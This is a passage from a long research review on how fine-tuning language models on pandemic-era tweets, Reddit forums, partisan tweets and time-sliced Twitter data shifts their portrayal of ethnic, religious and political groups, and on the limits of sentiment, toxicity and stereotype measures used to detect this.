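Feldman and colleagues point out that these completions show how Twitter users talk about a group's feelings. To find out how members of the group describe themselves, they suggest a prompt such as "I am an Asian. I have been feeling". This would make the speaker a member of the group, but the sentiment score would still fall if the speaker described being harassed.

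Scoring toxicity instead wouldn't solve the problem, because a classifier can give a high score to a sentence that is disturbing but doesn't insult the group it mentions. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, generated text with GPT-2 and found that a classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.98 out of 1 to a sentence in which a bride is raped.

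Regard, the measure Wald and Pfahler recommended, comes closer to what is needed. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* and gave examples in which it differs from sentiment. A description of a person known for kindness who died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard, and the labels are reversed for a description of a pimp whose friend was happy.

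How closely sentiment matches regard depends on the prompt. Sheng and colleagues had people label completions for both. The two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.95 for prompts about reputation, such as "was known for", and 0.70 for prompts about jobs, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking. When they replaced the human sentiment labels with VADER's scores, the correlations with regard fell to 0.69 and 0.54. "[Group] are like a" is completed with a description, so it resembles the reputation prompts. Its sentiment scores are probably a better guide to hostility than those for the "feeling" prompt, though mentions of illness or death can still lower them.

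A positive label can also be misleading. One GPT2-large completion described Chinese people as "very loyal to their own" and full of "great energy". This is friendlier than the chinavirus model's comparison with a bat-eating snake, but it is still a stereotype.

Researchers still use regard. For prompts about subjects with a grim history, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) adds a correction that subtracts the negative regard of a reference text from that of the model's output. A similar correction could help with pandemic prompts, because even a neutral account of events may describe a lot of illness and death.

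The choice of scoring tool can reverse a result. Akyürek and colleagues compared GPT-2 completions about women and men. VADER rated those about women as slightly more positive, with a ratio of 1.03, while another sentiment classifier gave a ratio of 0.94. Toxicity was 7% higher for women when completions were ten tokens long and 43% higher at fifty tokens. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) reports some evidence of dialect bias in Flair, which rated text containing African American English expressions as more negative in YouTube and interview data, though the evidence from Twitter was less clear. Effects of this size are unlikely to explain the 40-point Fauci gap, but they could change the order of groups with similar scores in the six-group chart, which is based on one prompt and one tool.

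### Polling a model, and the test on restaurant reviews

Feldman and colleagues wanted a substitute for opinion polls, which are slow and expensive, rather than evidence that training on tweets harms a model. A model that repeated the prejudices of its corpus was therefore working as intended. It could also supply answers where real posts were scarce. Only six of their 18.7 million tweets contained the words "The pandemic was caused by", far too few to analyse, but the covid model could complete the sentence a thousand times. As recently as 2026, *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* presented the related method of Jiang and colleagues as a way to study partisan views.

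Feldman and colleagues had no independent measure of what the Twitter users in the pandemic study believed, so they could not check whether the model's answers were accurate. Their 2022 follow-up used Yelp restaurant reviews because each has a star rating, which is a direct measure of the writer's opinion. They again used the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and Flair, and took their data from nearly 1.8 million reviews of American-style restaurants.

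The researchers first trained models on lines containing only the stars and votes each review had received, to see how much data GPT-2 needed to reproduce the statistics. The correlation with the real figures was 0.62 for 12,000 lines, 0.86 for 25,000 and 0.96 for 50,000. The chinavirus and sars-cov-2 corpora were both in the size range where these models were still inaccurate, although results from rows of numbers may not carry over to tweets.

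Next they trained a model on 50,000 reviews with their star ratings and had it generate 10,000 more. The distribution of ratings in the 9,228 usable results had a correlation of 0.996 with the real one, compared with 0.48 for GPT-2 before fine-tuning. Generated reviews that Flair labelled positive averaged 4.45 stars, against 4.44 in the real data.

Real reviews containing "No vegetarian options" were mostly negative, but the fine-tuned model generated mostly positive reviews when prompted with those words. The correlation with the real star ratings was −0.63. Training on equal numbers of reviews for each star rating did not fix this. GPT-2 had favoured four-star reviews before fine-tuning, and Feldman and colleagues suggest that this tendency may have persisted.

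This failure weakens the evidence from the pandemic study. The covid model was also trained on a large, mixed corpus, and its blame prompt did not appear in the tweets. The Yelp model shows that matching a corpus on average doesn't guarantee the right answer to a particular prompt, or even the right direction. The base model's tendencies made the Yelp answers too positive. For a group that GPT-2 already portrayed negatively, those tendencies could just as easily make the answers too negative, and a researcher would then wrongly attribute the hostility to the tweets.

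The team solved this by training five separate models, one for each star rating. Across these models, the ratio of positive to negative completions correlated with the ratio in the real reviews at 0.9997. The team then removed every review containing "vegetarian options" from the training data, retrained the models and asked them about vegetarian options. For three-star reviews, 37.6% of the completions were positive, close to the 40.3% in the real reviews that the team had held back.

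They report that this was more accurate than estimates from small samples of 8 to 26 real reviews. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because they generated 1,000 completions with it, and the small samples are inaccurate mainly because of their size. The test is still good evidence that a fine-tuned model can answer a question its corpus never addressed, at least when the training text comes from people with similar opinions and the question concerns a restaurant. It doesn't test whether the model would portray an ethnic group as the writers of its training text would, and Flair is better suited to reviews than to tweets about people.

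Feldman and colleagues believe that separate models worked better because one-star and five-star reviewers use language so differently that they form distinct populations. They planned to return to Twitter data and train separate models on left-wing, right-wing and other groups in the COVID-19 debate.

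## Comparing models trained on different online communities

*Polling Latent Opinions*, the later study of restaurant reviews, got its best results by training a separate model for each star rating. Researchers can compare online communities in the same way, by fine-tuning a copy of one base model on each community's posts with the same settings and giving every copy the same prompts. They also give those prompts to the base model to measure how much fine-tuning changed each copy's output. Feldman and colleagues did not prompt the base model when they tested their pandemic tweet models.

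Training a copy on all the communities mixed together also helps, since some changes come from social media writing in general. When Ghaffari and colleagues did this with Reddit replies, the difference in tone between the model's replies and real ones fell from 0.302 before fine-tuning to 0.090 after. It fell to 0.067 when the training data also named the subreddit (a forum within Reddit) that each reply came from. About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore needed no information about communities. The model did learn something about each forum, though. A classifier used to identify which of ten subreddits a generated reply was imitating scored 0.26, against about 0.10 for guessing.

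### Six forums and one base model

Wald and Pfahler fine-tuned GPT-Neo on six datasets of 1.5 to 2.8 million training examples each. Two of the datasets concern the pandemic. One contains posts and comments from across Reddit that mentioned COVID-19. The other contains a year of posts and comments from r/NoNewNormal, a now-banned subreddit that opposed pandemic restrictions. The remaining four come from the stock-trading forum WallStreetBets, several cryptocurrency subreddits, a Christian forum and a Muslim forum.

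Each training example consisted of a post and one comment on it, separated by a marker, so the models learned to write replies. The researchers then wrote six templates, such as "What do you think about ...?" and "My friends are ...", and filled the gaps with words for 15 groups to make 266 prompts. Each model completed every prompt 50 times, and the researchers scored the completions for sentiment with VADER and for toxicity with Detoxify.

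Wald and Pfahler mostly avoided comparing raw scores between models, because a forum about a disease will have a gloomier tone than others whoever its users mention. They compared groups within each model instead. Their tables also make it possible to calculate how the gap between two groups changed during fine-tuning:

change in gap = (A_after − B_after) − (A_before − B_before)

Here A and B are the average scores for the two groups. If training lowers both averages by the same amount, the change is zero.

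### Which gaps changed

The published averages give these gaps in sentiment, where a negative number means that completions about the first group were more negative:

| Gap in sentiment | Base model | After general COVID posts | After r/NoNewNormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian minus white | +0.092 | +0.085 | −0.007 |
| Black minus white | −0.070 | −0.031 | −0.067 |
| Jewish minus Christian | −0.064 | −0.027 | −0.147 |
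| Muslim minus Christian | −0.130 | −0.025 | −0.137 |

Both pandemic models generated much less positive text than the base model. The average tone score across all 15 groups fell from 0.245 to 0.010 after fine-tuning on general COVID posts and to 0.042 after fine-tuning on r/NoNewNormal, and every group's score fell in both models. Although the general COVID posts lowered the average more, they left the Asian–white gap almost unchanged and narrowed the other three.

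The r/NoNewNormal posts had a more selective effect. The averages for white and Black people fell by nearly the same amount, 0.224 and 0.221, while the average for Asians fell by 0.323. Among the religious groups, the averages fell by 0.181 for Christians, 0.188 for Muslims and 0.264 for Jews. The similar falls for Christians and Muslims make it unlikely that the gap between Jews and Christians widened only because the posts were favorable to Christians.

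The Asian average fell by 0.310 after fine-tuning on the general posts and by 0.323 after r/NoNewNormal, so someone who prompted the models only about Asians would have missed the difference between the two corpora.

By contrast, the model trained on the Christian forum kept most of the base model's positive tone, averaging 0.224 across the 15 groups. But its score for Muslims fell from 0.170 to 0.080 while its score for Christians rose slightly, so the gap between them widened from −0.130 to −0.236. A general fall in tone and a shift against one group can therefore each occur without much of the other.

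These changes also qualify two of Wald and Pfahler's conclusions. They call r/NoNewNormal's model the only one with an anti-Asian bias. That model lost the base model's favourable gap for Asians, but its average for Asians was about level with its average for white people and above its average for Black people. They also describe the general COVID model as biased against Black people, who had the lowest average of any group, at −0.110. The base model already had this bias, and fine-tuning reduced it on this measure.

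The same distinction applies to the three keyword models, in which sentiment toward Chinese people turned "decisively negative". A low score alone doesn't establish a shift against Chinese people, since the general COVID model's score for Asians also fell to about zero without a shift against them. The tweet result is somewhat stronger evidence because Chinese people stood out from the other groups.

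The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wald and Pfahler included "Chinese", "Indian" and "Japanese" among their keywords for Asians and published only the combined average. Extra hostility toward Chinese people alone would have had less effect on that average. People who tweeted about the pandemic may also have differed from those who discussed it on Reddit.

### Noise and disagreement between the scores

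Wald and Pfahler give no margins of error, but they can be estimated roughly. Their 91 keywords produced 266 prompts, or about three each, which implies roughly 1,200 completions each for Asian and white people, 600 for Jews and 300 for Christians. If individual sentiment scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is plausible on a scale from −1 to 1, the standard error would be about 0.03 for the change in the Asian–white gap after fine-tuning on r/NoNewNormal (−0.099) and about 0.05 for the change in the Jewish–Christian gap (−0.083). Sampling noise could therefore more easily explain the change in the Jewish–Christian gap.

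Even these estimates are optimistic, because completions of the same prompt tend to resemble each other and the variation between training runs is unknown. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset.

The toxicity scores provide a second check. In this table, a positive number means that completions about the first group were more toxic:

| Gap in toxicity | Base model | After general COVID posts | After r/NoNewNormal |
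|---|---|---|---|
| Asian minus white | −0.042 | −0.049 | −0.032 |
| Black minus white | +0.021 | +0.009 | +0.055 |
| Jewish minus Christian | +0.025 | −0.028 | +0.090 |

Both scores give the same result for Jews, which makes this the best supported of the r/NoNewNormal results despite the small sample. Wald and Pfahler speculate that people who deny the pandemic are more likely to believe other conspiracy theories, many of which are antisemitic. The toxicity scores give little support to the anti-Asian result, since the gap changed by only 0.01 and completions about Asians were still less toxic than those about white people.

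For Black people, the sentiment gap barely changed but the toxicity gap more than doubled. One completion from the r/NoNewNormal model described Black people as too stupid to use a computer. A few such insults could widen the toxicity gap without changing the sentiment gap much, especially if the model's completions about white people were also negative. The sentiment table alone therefore does not rule out that training on this forum biased the model against Black people.

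Sentiment and identity-attack scores disagree even more sharply for the WallStreetBets model. Its sentiment was higher for Jews than for Christians or Muslims, and the researchers call the model pro-Judaism. Yet its completions about Jews had the highest average identity-attack score of any model, 0.073. Nearly all of its output contained abusive language or talk of banning a user, so small differences in its sentiment scores are probably weak evidence of religious bias.

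The keywords themselves also cause scoring errors, because repeating "rich" raises a completion's VADER score and repeating "poor" lowers it. This helps explain why the base model had a VADER gap of −0.420 between poor and rich people but only a small difference in toxicity. The gap shrank to −0.265 after fine-tuning on general COVID posts and to −0.174 after fine-tuning on r/NoNewNormal. If the fine-tuned models repeated the keywords less often, the gap would have shrunk even with no change in how they portrayed poor people. Subtracting one model's gap from another's removes this error only if it is the same size in both.

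The keyword chosen for a group can also change what a completion is about. The researchers used "bi" for bisexual people, and its other meanings may account for some of the surprisingly positive scores. Some completions also mention several groups, or a related group instead of the one in the prompt.

### Republican and Democratic tweets

Jiang and colleagues applied the design to the two main US parties, as others later did with partisan Reddit posts and news articles. They started with about 1.07 million active US Twitter users and inferred each user's party from the politicians they followed. Users counted as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. The team fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 separately on each side's tweets, using about 4.76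 million per side posted between January 2019 and 10 April 2020. The tweets were not selected by subject, so they aren't event corpora, but they include the first weeks of the pandemic.

The two models gave different likely next words for "Dr. Fauci is a":

| Republican model | Democratic model |
|---|---|
| liar, 2.96% | hero, 10.36% |
| joke, 2.67% | true, 3.63% |
| hero, 2.13% | national, 2.08% |
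| doctor, 1.62% | physician, 2.06% |
| great, 1.61% | great, 1.93% |

The models differ clearly, but the Republican model's predictions were mixed. "Hero" came third, not far behind "liar", and none of the five words had a probability above 3%. In a national survey from the same month, Republicans gave Fauci an average rating of 58 out of 100, compared with 67 among Democrats. The Republican model's top word would therefore be a poor summary of what the party's supporters thought of him.

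### Checking the models against a survey

Jiang and colleagues tested the method mainly against a survey by the American National Election Studies, an academic project, which asked 3,080 adults in April 2020 to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100. For each of the 30 items, they generated 1,000 completions from each model and averaged their sentiment. They predicted that the party whose model produced the more positive completions would also give the item a higher rating in the survey. The training tweets ended on the day the survey began, so the models could not have learned from reactions to its results.

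The best prompt, "X is the" or "X are the", gave the correct party 97.3% of the time on average over five repetitions. With 30 items, this means four repetitions got 29 right and one got all 30. The missed item was "White people", whom Republicans rated at 77 and Democrats at 71. Only the ratings of Asian people differed less between the parties.

The score is impressive, but some alternatives came close. Always predicting "Democrats" would have been right for 70% of the items. Searching the tweets for each name and averaging the sentiment of the matches got 28 of the 30 items right (93.3%) when the search used surnames and similar short terms. The fine-tuned models also got 93.3% when VADER replaced the researchers' usual sentiment classifier. The wording of the prompt mattered more than the classifier, since the name alone gave only 84.7%. Because the team compared four wordings on the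 same 30 items, the best result probably overstates the method's accuracy slightly.

Training a separate model on each party's tweets made a large difference. When the researchers instead fine-tuned one model on both parties' tweets and began its prompts with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think", it scored between 38% and 53%. They suggest that the opposing attitudes in the combined tweets cancelled each other out.

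The survey check has an important limitation for research on hostility because it tests only whether the models correctly predict which party is more favourable to a group. Both models could be far too negative about that group and still pass. In the survey, both parties' average ratings of Asian people were above 60. If both models had produced mostly hostile completions about Asians, with slightly more from the Republican model, the prediction would still have counted as correct.

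The models also reflected the views of Twitter users rather than voters. Both rated the Democratic politician Andrew Yang highly. In the search of real tweets, he ranked first of the 16 figures among Democrats and third among Republicans, but in the survey he ranked eleventh and eighth. In this case the mismatch arose because the tweets did not represent party supporters well, not because the models had learned the tweets poorly.

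### More recent checks

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuned models reproduce the connections between a group's opinions as well as its answers to single questions. They used the models from *OpinionGPT* (2023), which were fine-tuned on subreddits such as r/AskAGerman, where anyone can ask a question but only members of the group are supposed to answer. The researchers asked models of ten groups 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. For comparison, they also asked the base model, Phi-3, with and without an instruction to answer as a member of the group.

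Fine-tuning brought the answers closer to the real survey for all ten groups, and closer than instructing the model did for eight of them. Williams and colleagues then checked whether the models reproduced how answers go together in the real survey, where groups that score high on one question tend to score high or low on certain others. The fine-tuned models' pattern had a correlation of only 0.09 with the real one, compared with 0.16 for the instructed model and 0.999 between two halves of the real survey. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the fine-tuned models' correlation fell to −0.02.

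A model can thus be roughly right about many separate questions and still be wrong about how a community's opinions relate to each other. For example, a community's model might answer questions about pandemic restrictions accurately but not portray Chinese people as the community does. Phi-3 is a small model, and larger ones might do better.

Many online communities have no matching survey. *Modeling the Hive Mind* (2024) adds that surveys miss emotional reactions, which are very important in studies of hostility. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024) describes a cheaper way to check models trained on separate Reddit communities. GPT-4o wrote both the training material and the multiple-choice test questions, at a cost of about $2 for political communities and $5 for diet communities. But if GPT-4o misrepresented a community, the same mistake could enter both the training and the test, so good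 results are weaker evidence than agreement with an independent survey.

Newer models may not need fine-tuning to imitate a community. *Handle with CARE* (2026) compares simulated reactions with real ones in 207 subreddits, and reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched a community's attitudes much better when the prompt described that community. This result is useful for simulation, but it does not measure what a model would learn from the community's posts.

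### Copied tweets

Jiang and colleagues also checked how many of their models' generated tweets already existed in the training data. Ignoring capitalization, they found that 64.9% of the Republican model's tweets and 69.6% of the Democratic model's did. These figures are for the "X is the" prompts, which gave the best survey result.

To reduce the repetition, they recommend training for fewer than their ten passes through the data and avoiding greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the likeliest next token. But they also report sampling 1,000 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1, which is inconsistent with having used greedy decoding. Greedy decoding would have produced the same response to a prompt every time. Some matches may be short, common phrases that the model could have composed without memorising a tweet.

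Even so, two-thirds of the output was already in the tweets, so the models were working partly like a search engine, which may be why a simple search did almost as well. The rates can't be applied to the other studies, because Wald and Pfahler trained for two passes, and Feldman and colleagues used a blame prompt that matched no tweet in their collection.

### "We" and "they"

A later experiment with the same partisan tweets suggests that hostility does not depend on so many passes through the data. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, fine-tuned twelve models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families. They kept most of the original training settings but made only one pass. They then had the models complete "We are" and "They are", and used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

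The odds of a negative label were 83% higher for "They are" sentences than for "We are" sentences before fine-tuning, and 550% higher after. These figures compare odds (the probability of an outcome divided by the probability that it doesn't happen), not percentages of sentences. If 20% of "We are" sentences were negative in both cases, about 31% of "They are" sentences would be negative before fine-tuning and 62% after.

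Hu and colleagues also tested whether this was only a general shift towards negative sentiment. They used one statistical model of sentences from before and after fine-tuning to estimate how much more the training affected "They are" sentences than "We are" sentences. Both kinds of sentence became less likely to be positive, but the drop was smaller for "We are" sentences, and "They are" sentences became especially likely to be negative. Ten other ways of scoring sentiment gave broadly similar results.

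The experiment had no comparison model trained on non-partisan tweets, so some of the effect may come from how people on Twitter use "they" in general. The published examples are mostly political. One Republican model wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", and a Democratic one compared "them" to Trump supporters. The result is good evidence of added hostility toward political opponents, but testing for hostility toward ethnic or religious groups would take separate prompts that name them.

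## Models trained before and after political events

Researchers can also compare models trained on posts from different periods. *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data* (Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados, 2024) does this for stereotypes. It tests 11 models, covering March 2020 to September 2022, from a quarterly Twitter series that Loureiro and colleagues began. The models were trained on general tweets, so the pandemic and the 2020 US election could affect them only as far as those events came up in ordinary conversation.

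To get a general sample, the researchers collected a fixed number of English tweets every five minutes by searching for ten very common words. They left out retweets, quotes, advertisements and posts with links or media. They then removed duplicates, near-duplicates and all tweets from the most active 1% of accounts, many of which they assumed were bots. These filters keep spam out of the sample, but they also remove shared news stories and slogans that many people copied.

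### The stereotype score

Zhou and colleagues used two sets of paired sentences, StereoSet and the newer *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020). In a typical CrowS-Pairs pair, one sentence describes people who live in trailer parks as alcoholics, and the other describes people who live in mansions the same way. StereoSet keeps the group the same and changes the description, for example from an "overbearing" mother to an "accomplished" one.

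The model rates each sentence by how probable it finds the words:

rating(S) = (1/n) × Σ aᵢ × log P(wᵢ | S)

Here n is the number of tokens in sentence S, P is the probability the model gives to token wᵢ when it can see the whole sentence, and aᵢ is the average attention the model pays to that token. The bias score is then

100 × (pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher rating) / (all pairs)

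A score of 50 is neutral, but opposite preferences can cancel out, so a model with that score may still favour stereotypes about one group and reject those about another.

The overall scores barely moved in two and a half years. Judging the movement in single categories requires some idea of how much scores vary by chance, and Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, provide one. They scored ten versions of Pythia, a research model with 410 million parameters, that differed only in their random seed. The table compares the standard deviations:

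| Category | Average score, quarterly models | Spread across 11 quarters | Spread across ten seeds (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 45.9 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| CrowS-Pairs, nationality | 42.4 | 1.91 | 2.48 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 42.9 | 5.30 | 1.74 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race or colour | 38.5 | 5.77 | 2.25 |
| StereoSet, overall | 57.2 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| StereoSet, religion | 56.0 | 4.81 | 2.74 |
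| StereoSet, race | 56.3 | 1.02 | 1.10 |

Nationality bias varied less across the quarters than across Pythia's seeds, so this test gives no sign that the pandemic changed it. Religious bias varied much more across the quarters than across the seeds, and its StereoSet score rose from 51 to 63 over the period.

The comparison with Pythia is rough, because its ten versions started from different random parameters. The quarterly models all descend from one RoBERTa model and should differ less by chance, which makes the religion result more credible. But the percentages in Yahia and colleagues imply that StereoSet's religion test has only 79 pairs, in which case a rise of 12 points means the preference changed in about ten of them. The two benchmarks also differ in direction, since the religion score stayed below 50 on CrowS-Pairs. Zhou and colleagues don't try to explain the rise, and the score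 doesn't show which religion it concerns.

Scores change more over longer periods. The same team tested models trained on American English from successive decades between 1810 and 2000, and their nationality scores had a spread of 7.0. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on fiction from each decade since the 1950s. References to same-sex relationships rose from 0% to 10% between the 1980s and the 2000s.

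### Why the benchmarks could miss a new prejudice

The quarterly models learned something from the news, although their nationality score stayed flat. Loureiro and colleagues had them fill the gap in "So glad I'm ... vaccinated". The top answer was "not" throughout 2020 and "fully" from the second quarter of 2021. The models learned this change even though each quarter's new tweets were few compared with the roughly 90 million they had started with.

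A more likely reason is that the benchmarks don't cover the virus. Nangia and colleagues paid people in the United States to write sentences expressing or violating known stereotypes, and they note that the results cover only biases that are widely acknowledged there. An accusation that people had only begun to make in early 2020 was unlikely to be included. One pair reads "[Chinese/American] people are known to eat a lot of gross things", which is close to the talk about bats. But three of the five people who checked it labelled it as race and two as nationality. StereoSet has no nationality category.

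Averaging can also hide changes in bias. CrowS-Pairs originally had 159 nationality pairs, covering many countries. If five of them concerned Chinese people and the model's preference flipped towards the stereotype in all five, the score would rise by only 3.1 points. If the model came to favour more strongly a stereotype it already favoured, the score wouldn't change.

Training data in general may also have only a weak effect on these scores. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models with 1 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of text. The models' nationality scores had a standard deviation of 2.37, about the same as for Pythia models trained with different random seeds. Leaving Reddit out of one mixture changed the overall scores by 0.1 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.6 on StereoSet. In another model they tracked during training, most of the rise in bias came in the first 7% of pretraining.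 RoBERTa had therefore probably learned the familiar stereotypes long before it was trained on any tweets from 2020.

Tahmasbi, Schild and colleagues (2020) used a different method in *Go eat a bat, Chang!* and did find a new association in general tweets. They collected 222 million English tweets from a 1% random sample of Twitter between October 2019 and March 2020, and trained a separate word2vec model on each week's tweets. Word2vec represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. In the first week, the words closest to "chinese" included "taiwanese" and "cantonese". In the week that ended on 22 March, the second closest was "chinavirus".

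This is good evidence that the link reached ordinary conversation on Twitter, but it doesn't measure hostility. People who objected to "chinavirus" also used it near "chinese", and the third closest word that week was a fragment of "scapegoat". A rare word can also be a close neighbour, because the method compares the contexts in which words appear, not how often people use them.

Zhou and colleagues also analyzed the tweets, but for groups defined by gender, race, religion and age rather than nationality. They used a sentiment classifier to count the positive and negative tweets mentioning each group, then calculated the share of these that were negative. For tweets with women's names, the share ranged from 58% to 64% between quarters, with a standard deviation of 2.03. The standard deviation across five random subsets of a single quarter was only 0.16, so sampling noise does not explain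 the variation between quarters. They also found that tweets with men's names were far less negative, but this finding is less secure because the paper reports a share of about 30% for men in the quarterly results and about 60% in the subsets, although the subsets come from one of the same quarters.

The series also has no "before" model, because the researchers left out the one whose training data stopped at the end of 2019. Their first model had already trained on tweets from January to March 2020, so if the nationality score jumped in those months, their results would not show it.

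### Text from before and after Trump's inauguration

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, studied political leaning instead of stereotypes. Like Jiang and colleagues, they trained separate models on left-wing and right-wing text, but they added neutral text and a second source. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six corpora, one for each leaning from Reddit posts and one for each from news articles. They first removed any text that a hate speech classifier flagged, because they wanted to know how the remaining text would affect the models.

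The researchers measured political leaning with the political compass, an online test of 62 statements. It gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ... with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply, which another model classified as agreement or disagreement. In a hand-checked sample, that model correctly classified about 97% of the clear replies.

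Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. The largest reported shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 for the Reddit corpora and 0.64 for news. (A six-point shift in one of three corpora would alone make the average 2.00, so shifts in opposite directions presumably cancel in the published figure.) Training on more text for longer did not push the models to the extremes.

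The researchers then split every corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump became president, and trained new models on each half. Most of the later models were further from the centre than the earlier ones, which fits other evidence that Americans became more polarised. One of the exceptions was RoBERTa trained on later right-wing Reddit posts, which was further left on economics than its earlier counterpart, perhaps because of anti-establishment feeling on the right.

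The dividing date is awkward for studying Trump's rise because the "before" text includes his whole 2016 campaign. If the campaign had already changed how people wrote, the comparison understates its effect. The later Reddit corpora were also larger, with 558,125 posts compared with 237,525 on the left, and 558,400 compared with 374,673 on the right. More text can change a model more, even if the opinions in it are the same.

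A model can move away from the centre without becoming hostile to a group. One of the 62 statements is that "our race has many superior qualities", but others concern inflation, trade and taxes, and the two totals don't show which answers changed.

### Effects on detecting hate speech

Feng and colleagues then tested the effects on groups more directly. They fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for all five. Overall accuracy hardly differed, but the left-wing models were slightly better at detecting hate speech against most minorities. The right-wing Reddit model was the best at detecting it against white people but the worst when the target was men.

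It would be natural to conclude that the right-wing models overlooked hate against minorities, and the paper gives an example in which they missed a racist post about Asians. The detailed results for the Reddit models mostly point the other way. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags:

| Target | Left Reddit: precision | Left Reddit: recall | Right Reddit: precision | Right Reddit: recall |
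|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 80.8% | 87.0% | 76.4% | 87.4% |
| Muslims | 80.9% | 86.5% | 77.8% | 89.4% |
| Jews | 81.6% | 85.0% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| Asians | 82.9% | 87.0% | 80.3% | 87.3% |
| White people | 75.6% | 75.9% | 82.1% | 73.0% |

The right-wing model caught at least as much of the hate against all four minorities as the left-wing model did, but it did worse overall because it raised more false alarms. A website that used it would delete more harmless posts in the categories for Black people and Muslims, but would not leave more hate against them online. For white people, the right-wing model raised fewer false alarms and missed slightly more hate. The paper doesn't break down the original RoBERTa's results this way, so it isn't clear whether the left-wing training, the right-wing training or both caused the differences.

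Newer studies give a model a political persona in the prompt instead of training it on political text, and their results conflict. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) reports almost no effect. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that two larger models, given left-wing or right-wing personas, flagged more hate against the persona's own side. A smaller model flagged more of everything with a left-wing persona. A persona doesn't change the model's parameters, so neither study can show how training on political text affects a model.

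### Combining models of different leanings

Feng and colleagues propose using these differences by combining the predictions of several partisan models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on hateful and on harmless posts. The combination reached 90.2% on one version of the hate speech data, compared with 88.8% for the best single partisan model. It reached 90.9% on detecting false political claims, compared with 88.6%.

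Combining the models improved accuracy, but the gain may have little to do with politics. Combining several models usually helps even when they differ only in their random seed, because their mistakes partly cancel. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, a combination of several copies of RoBERTa trained on the same neutral text. It also doesn't report the combination's results by target group, so there is evidence that the proposal improves accuracy but not that it treats groups more fairly. Running several models takes more computing power, and the researchers add that people may have to settle the cases where the models disagree.

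They also suggest choosing the training text to suit the task. To detect white supremacist hate speech, for example, a developer might first train the model on posts from communities critical of white supremacy.

### What a comparison over time can show about cause

A difference between models trained before and after an event may come from the event itself or from something else that changed, such as the amount of training text. According to *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift* (2023), each quarterly Twitter model is trained on the earlier quarters' tweets as well as the new ones, so later models are trained on more text.

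Loureiro and colleagues ran a small experiment to separate the effect of newer tweets from the effect of more training. They measured their models' error in predicting tweets from the last quarter of 2021. Updating the previous model with tweets from that quarter cut the error from 4.565 to 4.463. Updating it with the same number of extra tweets from the previous quarter cut it to 4.534. About 30% of the improvement therefore came from more training. The proportion may differ for stereotypes, but the experiment is easy to repeat.

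The people posting may also change. A right-wing forum can become more extreme because its members change their minds or because new members join, and a model trained on its posts would look the same either way. Ahnert and colleagues avoided much of this problem by following the same Twitter users from week to week. The effects of other events are harder to rule out. Between March 2020 and September 2022, the United States had a pandemic, mass protests over police violence and a disputed election, and any of them could have affected a religion or race score.

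The evidence that an event changed how models portray a group is much stronger if the portrayal changes when the event happens and portrayals of comparable groups do not. Showing this requires repeated training runs and several models from before the event, to check that the change had not already begun. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues had all of this, so their results can show that models drift with their training text, but not that a particular event caused the drift.

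### Broad samples and keyword samples

The quarterly models showed little change in nationality bias, whereas Feldman and colleagues' keyword models became sharply negative about Chinese people. Sampling may partly explain this difference, although the most relevant figure is the share of hostile posts among those that mention the group.

As an invented example, suppose a broad sample of 4 million tweets has 8,000 that mention Chinese people, 800 of them hostile, while a keyword corpus of 15,000 tweets has 6,000 mentions, 3,000 of them hostile. Hostile tweets make up 0.02% of the broad sample and 20% of the keyword corpus, a thousandfold difference. Among only the tweets that mention Chinese people, the shares are 10% and 50%, a fivefold difference. The broad sample therefore pulls the model toward a lower rate of hostility than the keyword corpus does, because it also includes tweets about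 food, travel and language, but its effect is still substantial.

Filtering could widen the difference. If a few very active accounts posted much of the hostility, removing the most active 1% of accounts would remove most of it, and excluding retweets would remove copies of hostile posts.

But the studies also used different tests. Feldman and colleagues asked their models to complete sentences about Chinese people, while Zhou and colleagues used fixed pairs about long-established stereotypes. The quarterly models might have shown a clear change if the researchers had asked them to complete a sentence such as "Chinese people are ...". Loureiro and colleagues made the models public, so this would be easy to check.

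## Controlled experiments: the event, the platform or the training itself

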